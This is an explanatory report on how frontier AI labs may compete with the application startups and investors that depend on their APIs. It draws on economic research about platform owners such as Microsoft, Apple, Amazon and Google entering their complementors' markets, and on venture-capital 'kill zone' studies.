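# AI Labs as Competitors to Startups and to Their Own Investors

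## How startups depend on the labs they may have to compete with

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they also charge software firms to use their models through an API, which lets the firms' own programs send work to a model. Many startups have built a business on these APIs, selling legal assistants, coding tools and design software that run on a lab's model. The labs now sell these kinds of products too. In October 2026, Anthropic said it may compete with application startups "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

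Investors face this conflict too. Many venture funds own shares in both a lab and startups that buy from it, and some of the large technology companies that finance the labs sell competing products.

### Who supplies whom

Application companies sell finished software built on AI models. When a lawyer pays for one such product, Spellbook, and uses it to review a contract, the software sends the contract and a set of instructions to a lab's model. The lab charges for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) that goes in or comes out, so the application company's costs rise each time a customer uses its product. *Anthropic*, a November 2026 profile by the research firm Sacra, lists a price of $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out for the model Sonnet 5.5, and five times as much for the stronger Fable 5.1. A lab can also sell to firms that compete with each other. *The Economics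 of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models one lab that supplies two competing firms, a situation it describes as increasingly common.

The lab runs its models largely on machines rented from cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which fill their data centres with chips from Nvidia or of their own design. Tooling companies such as LangChain sell developers software for building, testing or running AI applications. LangChain's software can help an application company spread its requests over several labs' models.

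Some firms hold several of these positions at once. Google invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it, sells access to Claude through Google Cloud, and offers its own Gemini models on the same platform. Having a choice of models also doesn't guarantee a choice of the suppliers behind them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

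The labs need their customers too. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised cloud firms regardless of how much its customers use. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to companies that sign for several years and guarantee a minimum spend.

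### Three ways to displace a startup

A startup can lose its market even if no lab set out to compete with it. Above the Law's *Anthropic enters legal tech legal tech enters freefall* (2026) describes how legal AI companies usually take a lab's model, add legal instructions, safeguards and some connections to other software, and charge a subscription. People in the industry call a thin product of this kind a wrapper. Once a new general model can do the same work from a plain request, customers have little reason to keep paying for the wrapper. Beliūnas (2026), in *Build Where AI Labs Can’t Follow*, claims without giving a count that every release now wipes out a group of such startups. Beliūnas also says that Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, gets stronger with each new model because it runs long, regulated tasks that a general model does not replace.

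A lab can also launch a rival product. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released a plugin that reviews contracts for companies' legal departments. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) interpreted the launch as a warning to companies that sell wrappers. By June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) was describing a wider set of industry-specific tools as a threat to companies that build on Anthropic's models. A startup with a good product can still lose to the lab, since the lab pays no API mark-up on its own model.

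The lab can also limit the startup's access to its models. It can refuse access outright, as OpenAI proposed to do when it said it would withdraw its models from the code editor Cursor on November 12, 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes less obvious restrictions. The lab can answer a rival's requests more slowly, cap the amount of text it may send, withhold features, or reserve the strongest model for itself and chosen partners. Much of this is hard for outsiders to detect. A lab may also have innocent reasons to restrict access. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* (龙), a Chinese account of an August 2026 report by The Information, gives two reasons besides favouring the lab's own applications: fear that hackers will misuse a strong model, and concern about distillation,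 in which a competitor trains a cheap copy on a model's outputs.

### Two kinds of investor at risk

A lab can harm a venture fund through its portfolio companies, the firms in which the fund owns shares, even though the fund itself sells nothing that the lab could replace. If a lab's product takes a startup's customers, the startup's shares lose value, and the loss passes to the fund's limited partners, the institutions and people whose money it invests. If the fund also owns shares in the lab, a gain on those shares may offset part of the loss.

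A corporate investor in an AI lab can lose sales to the lab's products. Salesforce, which sells business software, holds a stake in Anthropic that Sacra puts at about $5 billion. If Anthropic sold a product that did the same work as Salesforce's software, the stake would rise in value but Salesforce's sales would fall. Google competes with Anthropic more directly, but it also earns money as a supplier. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting.

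Owning shares does not necessarily give such an investor a say in what the lab launches. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners."

### Why a supplier might stay out

Launching a contract-review product, unlike improving a general model, is a decision about contract review in particular, and a lab can weigh what it would gain against what it would lose. Economists studied this choice long before AI labs existed. In their terms, a platform owner has a product that other firms build on or sell through, and complementors make products that work with the platform. Entry means that the platform owner launches its own product in a market its complementors serve.

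Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, explain why even a monopolist often has reason to leave complementors alone. Buyers will pay more for a platform with good, cheap applications, so the owner can benefit from those applications by charging more for the platform. They call this "internalizing complementary efficiencies", or ICE.

Farrell and Weiser give the example of a game console maker. Suppose that competition among game developers gives each console buyer a benefit of $100, taking into account the price, quality and variety of the games, and that a monopoly in games would give only $70. If the console maker takes over the games market, buyers will pay $30 less for the console. If it then earns $20 per user on games, it loses $10 per user overall. If it earns $40, it gains $10, but on their assumptions the takeover would then have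 raised total value too. The console maker can also gain by entering the market with games that raise the benefit from $100 to $105, because it can then charge $5 more for the console.

On this argument, platform owners do enter when entry creates value. For example, entry can eliminate a mark-up. An application company pays the lab's mark-up and then adds its own, whereas a lab that sells the application itself needs only one. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a combined firm that uses only its own model cannot switch to a competitor's when that would be easier to adapt to the task.

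Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions to ICE, and some of them fit the labs well. ICE depends on the console maker being free to raise its price when the games improve. If a regulator caps that price, the console maker has reason to seek its profit in games instead. Farrell and Weiser call this exception Baxter's Law, after the US official who championed the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T. No regulator caps API prices, but competition can have a similar effect. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission for each use, limit what the labs can charge. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A lab with a thin margin on its API loses little profit when it drives an API customer away.

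A complement can also become a rival. Microsoft fought Netscape's web browser in the 1990s because, although the browser at first made Windows more useful, it might eventually have let other operating systems compete with Windows. An application company can similarly become a lab's rival by training a model. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A lab that expects this has a defensive reason to enter the application market, regardless of how much profit the application would bring.

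ICE also weakens when people can use the application without the platform. Farrell and Weiser imagine a monopoly hotel at a beach resort that also takes over the local restaurants. Overnight guests who expect expensive meals will pay less for their rooms, but day visitors don't rent rooms, so the hotel can profit from their meals without losing room revenue. Users of a legal assistant that runs on another lab's model are like the day visitors, because a lab that wins them over loses no API sales.

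Other exceptions arise when the owner wants to charge buyers different prices, when its managers misjudge their own interest, and when fear of regulation keeps a platform closed. The last exception is a failure of bargaining, which happens when inventors don't trust the platform owner. If the owner can squeeze an inventor once the invention exists, fewer people will invent for that platform. The owner would do better if it could promise fair treatment, but such a promise is hard to believe while the owner remains free to break it. Farrell and Weiser suggest that staying out of applications may be the most convincing guarantee. They note that AT&T spun off its equipment maker, Lucent, perhaps to reassure buyers who competed with other parts of AT&T. Anthropic has offered verbal assurances instead. In July 2026 Semafor quoted Anthropic's Mohiuddin as saying that the company was not trying to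 be "market replacers", and three months later the company reserved the right to compete in select categories.

### When entry pays

Let M be the yearly profit from the lab's own application, after the cost of building and running it. Let C be the API profit the lab loses in that market, and T the API profit it loses elsewhere because other customers become wary of depending on it. Entry pays if

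**M > C + T**

C and T count only losses that entry causes. If another lab is about to launch a contract-review product, some of the API profit from contract-review startups will disappear whether or not the first lab enters. C excludes that profit, so it is smaller than it looks.

In this invented example, a lab earns $40 million a year in API profit from contract-review startups and $500 million from all other application companies. In the first case, changing models is hard. The lab launches its own contract-review product, which earns $60 million and takes half of the startups' business, so the lab loses $20 million in API profit from them (C). The startups keep buying from the lab for their remaining business because switching would mean rebuilding their software. The lab also loses 2% of its API profit from the other companies, or $10 million (T). After both losses, it gains $30 million.

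If customers can switch easily, the startups take all their remaining business to another lab, and C rises to $40 million. They also compete harder because the lab can no longer slow or restrict the model they use, so M drops to $50 million. Wary customers in other markets can leave too, and the lab loses 10% of its API profit there, so T is $50 million. The lab now loses $40 million by entering the market.

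The last example is a lab that sells far more applications than API access. Its API business is a tenth of the size, with $4 million of profit from contract-review startups and $50 million from everyone else. Customers switch just as easily as before, and entering the contract-review market is very profitable.

| Invented case ($ million a year) | M | C | T | Gain or loss | Share of other API profit the lab can lose before entry stops paying |
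|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly API sales, switching hard | 60 | 20 | 10 | +30 | 8% |
| Mostly API sales, switching easy | 50 | 40 | 50 | −40 | 2% |
| Mostly applications, switching easy | 50 | 4 | 5 | +41 | 92% |

Over time, easy switching also has the opposite effect, because it pushes API prices down. As the margin on API sales shrinks, so do C and T, and a lab may end up entering its customers' markets because its API business has little profit left to protect.

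In Besanson's model, a lab that already competes with its customers faces a similar trade-off when it chooses how well to serve them. Serving rivals poorly sends users to the lab's own application, which benefits the lab more when that application has a high margin and its quality depends heavily on the AI model. But poor service also reduces API revenue, as rivals close or switch suppliers. The more readily they leave, the less reason the lab has to treat them badly. Besanson applies the model to the market of April 2026 and finds the strongest incentives for poor service at Google and OpenAI, and an elevated risk at Anthropic in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on Anthropic's API. However, the model includes only one lab, and many of the inputs are Besanson's judgments, so the ranking is an informed guess.

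Businesses in general seem to switch readily. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 US companies. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives Anthropic 41% of that market in May and OpenAI 39%, with customers moving between the two as new models appear. An application company that has tuned its product to one model may find switching harder, but some prepare for it. According to an Anthropic case study, Spellbook has Fable draw up criteria for a good answer, has its lawyers check them, and then looks for other models that come close. After Anthropic began to sell Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

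Evidence for T is thinner. 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that founders and software executives turned to cheaper models after seeing Anthropic launch tools that competed with other companies' products. Some of them may have switched because of price alone. The following month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a drift towards cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

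Of the two largest independent labs, Anthropic looks more like the invented lab that depends on API sales. According to Sacra, usage fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. Wary application companies could take away less than that 79%, because it includes businesses that pay by the token for their own staff to use Claude. But five customers supplied about a quarter of all revenue, so distrust among very few customers could make T large. OpenAI reaches more than a billion people a week through ChatGPT. A new OpenAI application starts with that audience, which raises M.

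## Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google as competitors on their own platforms

AI labs have competed with their customers for only a few years, so data on what happens to those customers are scarce. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google have a longer history of launching products that compete with firms selling on their platforms, and economists have measured how some of those firms reacted.

### Netscape

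In 1995 most people who browsed the web used Netscape's Navigator, and most of them ran it on Microsoft's Windows. That summer Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away. Microsoft feared Navigator could become a rival to Windows, because programmers could write software that ran inside the browser on several operating systems.

Microsoft also made Navigator harder to get. Its licences barred PC makers from removing Explorer's icon from the desktop. The company mixed Explorer's code with Windows code and left Explorer off the list of programs that users could delete. It also gave AOL, then the largest American internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop. In return, AOL agreed to promote Explorer and to supply Navigator to only a small share of its subscribers.

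The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In June 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems. The judges did not object to Microsoft offering a free browser, but they condemned most of the licence terms, the deals with internet providers and the mixing of code, because Microsoft had used its control of Windows to close off Netscape's routes to customers. They also reversed a lower court's finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, and cancelled that court's order to split the company in two.

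Nobody could prove that Navigator would have grown into a real rival to Windows, but the judges decided that the government only had to show that Navigator had reasonably looked like a threat when Microsoft acted. By the time they ruled, however, Netscape was no longer an independent company, because AOL had bought it in 1999. Antitrust action has rarely helped firms whose platform owner competes with them. *Friends or foes?*, a 2019 survey by the economist Feng Zhu, treats the Microsoft trial and the European Union's fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service as among the few exceptions.

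### Watson and Sherlock

Apple's Sherlock began in 1998 as a tool for searching files and the web. In 2001 a small firm called Karelia released Watson, a companion program for the Mac that fetched information such as film times and share prices and displayed it without a browser. The following year Apple released Sherlock 3, which did much the same and came with the operating system. Watson still worked, but Mac users had less reason to pay for it.

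Developers have called this kind of entry "sherlocking" ever since, and they watch Apple's announcements for new cases. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Apple sometimes releases a separate app, such as its translation app, which people can ignore or delete. At other times it builds a feature into the iPhone's operating system, so everyone who updates their phone receives it.

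### Intel's reassurances

Intel took a different approach from Microsoft and Apple. It makes processors for PCs, and buyers have little use for a faster processor without devices and software that need it. Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson published a field study of Intel's policy in 2007. According to the summary in *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018), Intel tried to avoid competing with the firms that built on its processors, but entered their markets when their products contained new interfaces, the connections through which other products reach the platform. An outside firm that controlled such a connection could have held up everyone else who needed it.

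Even when Intel entered a market, it organised itself to signal that it wanted other firms to make money. For example, it did not require the lab that helped develop USB to profit from it. An earlier study by Gawer and Michael Cusumano found that Intel also sometimes entered because it was dissatisfied with existing products and hoped that competition would improve them.

Intel's restraint was also in its own interest. Intel needed other firms to invest heavily in products that were useless without its chips, and a firm that expected Intel to take its market wouldn't invest. Farrell and Weiser call this danger a failure of bargaining.

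Sellers on Amazon risk much less. Someone who already stocks a toy needs only a seller account and a product page to list it, and may make a profit even if Amazon takes over most of the sales a few months later. Zhu and Liu therefore expected Amazon to be less cautious than Intel about entering its complementors' markets.

### What Amazon chose to sell

Zhu and Liu collected data from Amazon's website in June 2013 and April 2014. They covered electronics, home and garden goods, toys and sports equipment, and checked 0.5% of the products in each subcategory. In the first round they found 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later Amazon itself was selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

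Amazon tended to choose products that were already successful. Zhu and Liu used a regression to estimate how each characteristic changed the odds of entry, holding the others constant. Amazon was more likely to enter when a product had better sales, and an average rating above four stars raised the odds by 25% compared with having no ratings. Doubling the price raised the odds by 18%, and doubling the number of outside sellers raised them by 22%, although economists usually expect a crowded market to deter entrants. These effects are modest in absolute terms, since a 25% rise in the odds would take a product's chance of entry from 3% to about 3.7%.

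Amazon was less likely to enter when a product needed more work from its sellers. Zhu and Liu measured this effort by counting sellers' answers to shoppers' questions on Amazon's product pages. One extra answer a month lowered the odds of entry by about 10%. Amazon may have wanted to keep sellers making that effort or to avoid doing the work itself, and the data fit either motive. Either might also keep an AI lab from competing with a startup whose product depends on a lot of specialist work around the model.

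Amazon set its seller fees by category, from 6% of the price for computers to 45% for accessories for its Kindle e-reader. Raising a fee to take more of one product's profit would have pushed up prices across the category and encouraged sellers to move to eBay or Walmart. Amazon could target individual products by selling them itself. A lab that charges every application company the same price per token has a similar reason to enter the most profitable markets directly.

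To measure the effects of entry, Zhu and Liu paired each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it had not. Prices were about the same in the two groups, but Amazon's free delivery saved buyers an average of $1.84. The products that Amazon had entered also sold more, with sales-rank numbers 57% lower (a lower number means more sales). Cheaper delivery may explain some of the difference, and Amazon may also have displayed its own offers more prominently. In each group, more than 40% of the original sellers had dropped the product by the second round, and the share was 6 percentage points higher where Amazon had entered.

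Sellers who lost a product to Amazon also cut back elsewhere. Zhu and Liu compared 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones and found that the affected sellers reduced the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to the others, even though Amazon had entered only 1.59 of an affected seller's products on average. The affected sellers also became 2.4 percentage points less likely to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service. This retreat costs Amazon business outside the market it enters, much like T, the loss from wary customers in the inequality M > C + T. Zhu and Liu could not tell how large the cost was, because other sellers may have joined and the extra shoppers may have been worth more.

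The study probably understates Amazon's interest in popular products. By June 2013 Amazon had had years to pick the best ones, and the sample contains only what was left. When Zhu and Liu looked only at products that outside sellers had launched in 2013, most of the effects were stronger. The finding about sellers is less certain because, with only two rounds of data, they could not check whether the affected sellers were already shrinking before Amazon entered.

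### Amazon's use of sellers' data

Amazon runs the marketplace, so it can see what its competitors sell and how much they earn. Zhu and Liu could not observe how Amazon used this information, but they cite the journalist Brad Stone's interviews with current and former executives, who indicated that Amazon learned from the marketplace which products to sell. In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had used data about individual sellers to develop Amazon's own-brand products.

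The European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon in 2019. In November 2020 it took the preliminary view that Amazon fed non-public data about sellers, such as their orders, revenue and visitor numbers, into the automated systems of its retail business. The Commission argued that this let Amazon focus on the best-selling products and avoid much of the normal risk of retail. It also began to investigate whether Amazon favoured its own offers and those of sellers who used its delivery service.

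Amazon settled both cases in December 2022 with commitments that the Commission made legally binding. It promised that neither employees nor automated systems in its retail business would use non-public data from the independent sellers it competes with. It also promised to treat all sellers equally when it chooses the offer behind the main purchase button, which handles about 80% of purchases. If a second offer differs enough from the first in price or delivery, Amazon must show that one as well. Sellers in its Prime programme may choose their own delivery firms. The promises about Prime and the second offer run for seven years and the rest for five. The Commission closed the cases without ruling that Amazon had broken the law, but it can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover if it breaks its promises.

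The commitment on data still leaves Amazon with plenty of information. Zhu and Liu used only data from Amazon's public pages, such as prices, ratings and sales ranks, and could predict which products Amazon was more likely to enter. Amazon's employees can read the same pages. The commitment matters more for facts that outsiders cannot see, such as a seller's exact revenue. Similarly, an AI lab knows how much each API customer buys, even if it doesn't read what the customer sends.

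The commitments cover only Europe. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it favours its own offers and pressures sellers to use its delivery service. A bill introduced in Congress in 2021 and reintroduced in 2026 would bar large platforms from using business users' non-public data to compete with those users. Leyden notes that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products.

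### Android developers before Google arrived

Firms may change their plans well before a platform owner enters their market. Studying this requires moments when entry has become more likely but has not yet happened, and Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, found them in the rivalry between Apple and Google. They listed 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple had released an app or iPhone feature that competed with outside developers. Google entered the same market on Android in 84% of the cases, and Apple had entered first in 80% of those. By these figures, when Apple entered a market that Google had not, Google followed about four times in five, so an Android developer had good reason to worry when Apple launched a similar product.

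Wen and Zhu had suitable data for three of these markets: flashlight apps, podcast apps, and apps that work like Guided Access, an iPhone feature that locks the phone to a single app. They compared the threatened Android apps with unthreatened apps in the same category. Developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised prices by 1.8%. A developer that expects to lose users soon has less reason to build features that will pay off later, and more reason to earn what it can from its remaining users.

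The same developers stayed on Android, where they released 4% more updates for their existing apps in other markets and introduced between 3% and 10% more new apps. Wen and Zhu suggest that some of this shift may have benefited consumers, because many of the threatened apps had the same features.

Developers with popular apps instead increased innovation, by 7.8% on the threatened apps and by 15% on their others. Wen and Zhu had predicted this because a popular app can become a strong competitor if Google stays out, and an attractive purchase if Google decides to enter.

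Three markets are a small base for general conclusions, especially since one is flashlight apps, which are easy to copy. Android developers may also have taken Apple's launches as a sign that a market was worth serving. If so, the estimates combine the effects of fear of Google and better prospects for the product, and fear alone might have reduced innovation by more than 5.1%.

### Google Photos

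Google's entry into photography apps had the opposite effect on updates. On May 28, 2015, it released Google Photos, a free app for storing, organising and editing pictures. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 1,266 photography apps and 5,700 entertainment apps from three months before the launch to three months after. They searched developers' update notes for words such as "feature" and "new" to separate major updates from fixes.

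Before the launch, photography and entertainment apps followed nearly the same trend. Afterwards, the monthly probability of a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points for photography apps compared with entertainment apps. This was a very large increase, since on average only 1.8% of apps in the whole sample received a major update in a given month. New apps also appeared more often in Google's photography rankings.

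Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. The first, which they call racing, is that Google's product makes rival apps look worse, so their developers hurry to catch up. But the ratings of photography apps did not fall, and apps whose ratings had dropped were no more likely to be updated. The second explanation is attention. The launch was widely reported, Google Photos had 100 million monthly users within five months, and some of the people who became interested in photo apps may have tried others too. Photography apps received more reviews after the launch. When the researchers accounted for this increase, their estimate of the effect on updates fell from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points, which would mean that attention explained a little over a third of the effect.

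The evidence for attention has a weakness, since an update that adds a feature can itself prompt reviews. The comparison with entertainment apps is also uncertain, because anything else that affected photography apps in the summer of 2015 would appear in the results as an effect of Google's entry. The published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* uses a slightly smaller sample of 6,620 apps and reaches the same main result. It also finds that the attention effect was stronger for larger developers and for those with more varied products.

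### Why the results differ

The table sets these three studies beside Leyden's, which covers many more cases of entry.

| Study | Event | Comparison group | Response of the affected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Liu | Amazon begins to sell 4,852 products | Similar products that Amazon did not enter, and their sellers | Sellers offer 24.1% fewer products on Amazon |
| Wen and Zhu | Google becomes likely to enter three app markets | Unthreatened apps in the same category | 5.1% less innovation and 1.8% higher prices on threatened apps |
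| Foerderer and colleagues | Google releases Photos | Entertainment apps | Major updates become more likely by 9.6 percentage points a month |
| Leyden | Apple enters 22 app markets | Similar apps on Google Play | About 22% fewer new apps, and more existing apps charge a price |

Timing explains part of the difference. Wen and Zhu studied developers who expected Google to enter but had not yet seen its product. These developers faced losing users without yet getting the publicity that a Google launch brings. Foerderer and colleagues studied the three months just after Google Photos launched, when publicity was at its height. Google had not announced Photos in advance and had seldom entered app markets before, so developers had little chance to cut back early. Three months is also too short to show whether developers kept investing once the attention faded.

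Attention does not always help outside developers, though. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) used monthly data on both companies' app stores and found that new Apple apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, while on Android a new Google app reduced the number of people using other developers' apps. However, a 2026 study by Jamison and Yu, which Leyden cites, covers many markets in both stores and finds that entry increases downloads of outside apps overall. The Google Photos result may therefore be partly due to how easily people can use one app to store photos and another to edit them.

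The effect of a platform owner's entry also depends on how closely its product resembles the others. Amazon sells exactly the same item as the outside seller, so a shopper needs only one of them. Apps usually differ. Leyden used a language model to compare the descriptions of Apple's products with those of other apps, and found no outside app that was nearly identical. After Apple entered, moderately similar apps gained ratings faster, which suggests rising demand. The most similar apps gained ratings more slowly, and their average scores also fell.

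Developers can also protect themselves by shifting their effort to other apps or platforms. The Android developers in Wen and Zhu's study put more work into other apps. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024), in *Competing with the platform*, studied what happened after Apple released its Files app for managing documents in 2017. As Leyden summarises their results, developers who sold only through Apple's App Store worked harder on the affected apps, while those who also sold on Android shifted effort there. An application company that can run on several labs' models has some of the same freedom, but if a lab enters its market, switching to another lab's model still leaves it competing with the first lab unless it also moves to another product.

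### Twenty-two entries by Apple

Leyden's study helps show how misleading results from single cases can be. It covers ten separate apps and twelve built-in features that Apple released between September 2016 and April 2021, and follows each market for nine months before and after the release. It uses Google Play as the comparison because Google generally did not enter the same markets at the same time.

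Apple's entry reduced the number of new apps by about 22% on average. The fall was statistically clear in 64% of the markets, while 9% had a clear rise. The average number of apps leaving the market hardly changed, but departures fell clearly in 32% of markets and rose clearly in 27%. Developers can keep an old app on sale at little cost, so an app's survival does not mean its business is healthy.

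Existing apps became 5.8 percentage points less likely to be free, even though Apple was giving its product away. Leyden's explanation is that Apple's free version attracts the people least willing to pay, and the remaining users will accept a price. Developers may also stop trying to build a large audience and try to earn more from their existing users, much as the developers Wen and Zhu studied did under threat. Zhu and Liu found almost no change in Amazon sellers' prices, but those sellers have little room to charge more for an item that Amazon also sells.

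The shift to paid apps came almost entirely from built-in features. When Apple added a feature to the operating system, the share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points and the average price rose by $0.59. When it released a separate app, the share barely changed and the price rose by $0.05. For an AI lab, adding a function to a chatbot people already use is closer to the first case than selling a standalone specialised product is.

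Leyden's figure for new apps includes any app that reached the top 200 in its category for at least one day. An earlier draft, from January 2026, used a slightly different list of entries and counted only apps that spent at least 10% of their days in the top 200. It found a fall of just 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. Apple may therefore have deterred mainly apps that would never have become very successful, which would matter less to venture investors, who depend on a few large successes. But the stricter rule left so few new apps that the draft's margin of error also includes a fall of 22%.

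## Facebook, Google and the "kill zone" in venture funding

Studies of sellers and app developers miss the firms that never started because no investor would fund them. By 2018 venture capitalists were calling the markets around the largest technology companies a "kill zone". They meant that investors avoided startups there because they expected one of those companies to copy, buy or crush them. Albert Wenger of Union Square Ventures, an early investor in Twitter, said the kill zone "is a real thing" with a massive effect on what could get funded. But the managing director of Menlo Ventures, quoted in Lexxion's *Venture capital and antitrust*, did not think venture capitalists were worrying about competition from the big platforms.

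Copying or crushing startups would understandably put investors off. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) proposed a reason why a rich company that buys startups might also deter new ones. This is more puzzling, because a sale to a larger company is one of the main ways venture investors make money, and economists had generally expected a rich buyer to attract startups.

### Why early users might wait

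Their theory concerns platforms such as social networks, where people prefer the service that others already use. A newcomer with better technology must first win over the "techies", who judge a service on its technical quality and put a lot of work into learning it. If techies expect the established platform to buy the newcomer soon, they can skip that work, because the buyer will build the better technology into the service they already have.

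Let q be the yearly benefit of the new technology to a techie, and s the techie's one-off cost of switching. Let m be the number of years that the newcomer stays independent after its first year. The techie switches early if

**(1 + m) × q > s**

Suppose the benefit is worth $10 a year and switching costs are spread evenly between $0 and $40. If the newcomer stays independent for three years, switching early brings $30 of benefit, and 75% of techies switch. If everyone expects a purchase after one year, switching early brings only $10, and 25% switch.

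If the purchase then falls through, ordinary users decide whether to move based on both the technology and how many people they will find on the new service. With fewer techies there, the technology has to be better before ordinary users will join. The newcomer is therefore worth less on its own, which lowers the price it can demand from the platform.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects investors. Suppose a platform and a startup would be worth $100 million combined. If acquisition talks fail, the platform will be worth $60 million and the startup $20 million. If the platform can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will pay $20 million. If the startup can make the offer instead, it will get $40 million, the full amount the acquisition would add to the platform's value. If the platform makes the offer four times out of five, the startup's owners can expect $24 million on average.

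If the law forbids the purchase, more techies switch, and the startup is worth $30 million on its own. A product that costs $27 million to develop is then worth funding, but it isn't when everyone expects a purchase. This result depends on who has more bargaining power. If the startup makes the offer four times out of five, its owners can expect $36 million from a sale, and the prospect of a purchase encourages investment, as economists had assumed.

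Kamepalli and colleagues think large platforms usually have the stronger position in acquisition talks. They can raise money more cheaply, so they can afford to wait, and they may copy the startup's product while the talks continue. The startup's owners often have much of their wealth in one company and fear ending up with nothing. A founder could promise never to sell, but few people would believe it, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, so the platform can offer a tempting price.

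In a 2022 revision, Kamepalli and colleagues replaced the techies with app designers, who must spend money adapting their apps to a newcomer's platform. The newcomer could pay them to adapt, but customers would then stop treating the number of apps as a sign of quality, and the established platform could outbid the newcomer. Kamepalli and colleagues favour rules that make competing networks work together, much as phone companies connect calls to each other's customers. A newcomer's users could then reach everyone on the established platform.

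### Nine large purchases

When Kamepalli and colleagues tested the theory, antitrust authorities had never blocked a major purchase by a large digital platform, so the researchers could not observe how investors would react to a ban. They instead treated each completed purchase as a signal that the authorities would allow similar ones. They found nine software companies that Google or Facebook had bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2016. Google bought YouTube, DoubleClick, AdMob, Postini, ITA Software, Waze and Apigee, and Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

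PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, uses an algorithm to score how similar two firms' business descriptions are. The main test covered startups that scored at least 80% against one of the nine acquired companies. Kamepalli and colleagues added up early-stage venture investment in these startups for each year from three years before a purchase to three years after. They divided each year's total by venture investment in all software companies to allow for booms and slumps.

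In the three years after an acquisition, startups similar to the acquired company had their share of venture funding fall by over 40% and their share of deals by over 20%. These figures compare each group of startups with its own level in the year of the acquisition. Regressions without that adjustment gave declines of 46% and 50%, respectively.

The comparison group consisted of 178 other software acquisitions worth more than $500 million. A chart of averages shows the funding share of similar startups rising by over 40% after these deals, but a regression that combines both groups finds a fall after these acquisitions too. According to Kamepalli and colleagues, investment fell about twice as much after Google's and Facebook's purchases, and the number of deals fell almost five times as much. The 2022 revision also reports that funding for startups similar to the platforms' targets was already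 declining before the purchases, so some of the later fall might have happened anyway.

Many of the similar startups may have hoped to sell to Google or Facebook. Once one of those companies chose its target, the others lost their likely buyer, and investors would have left even if no early users were waiting. Kamepalli and colleagues therefore repeated the test on startups that scored between 75% and 85%, which were less obvious replacements for the target. The falls were still large. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because those startups may have hoped for the same buyer. Kamepalli and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because it covers only nine purchases.

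### Conflicting results from larger samples

Bauer and Prado's *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups* (2023) summarises a much larger study of 32,367 venture deals worldwide from 2010 to 2020 and 392 acquisitions by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. An earlier conference abstract, *Effects of Big Tech Acquisitions on Start-up Funding and Innovation* (2021), gives the number of industry segments as 173.

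In the four quarters after an acquisition, the number of venture deals in the same segment rose by 20.1% worldwide. In the United States, deals rose by 21.1% and funding by 30.7%. In Europe, funding rose by 130.6%, with no clear change in the number of deals. Bauer and Prado suggest that investors take an acquisition as a sign that a segment has a future. The effects came mostly in the first two quarters and typically faded after a few more. When they compared segments with the same history of earlier acquisitions, they again found increases worldwide, but the results within the United States and Europe were weak.

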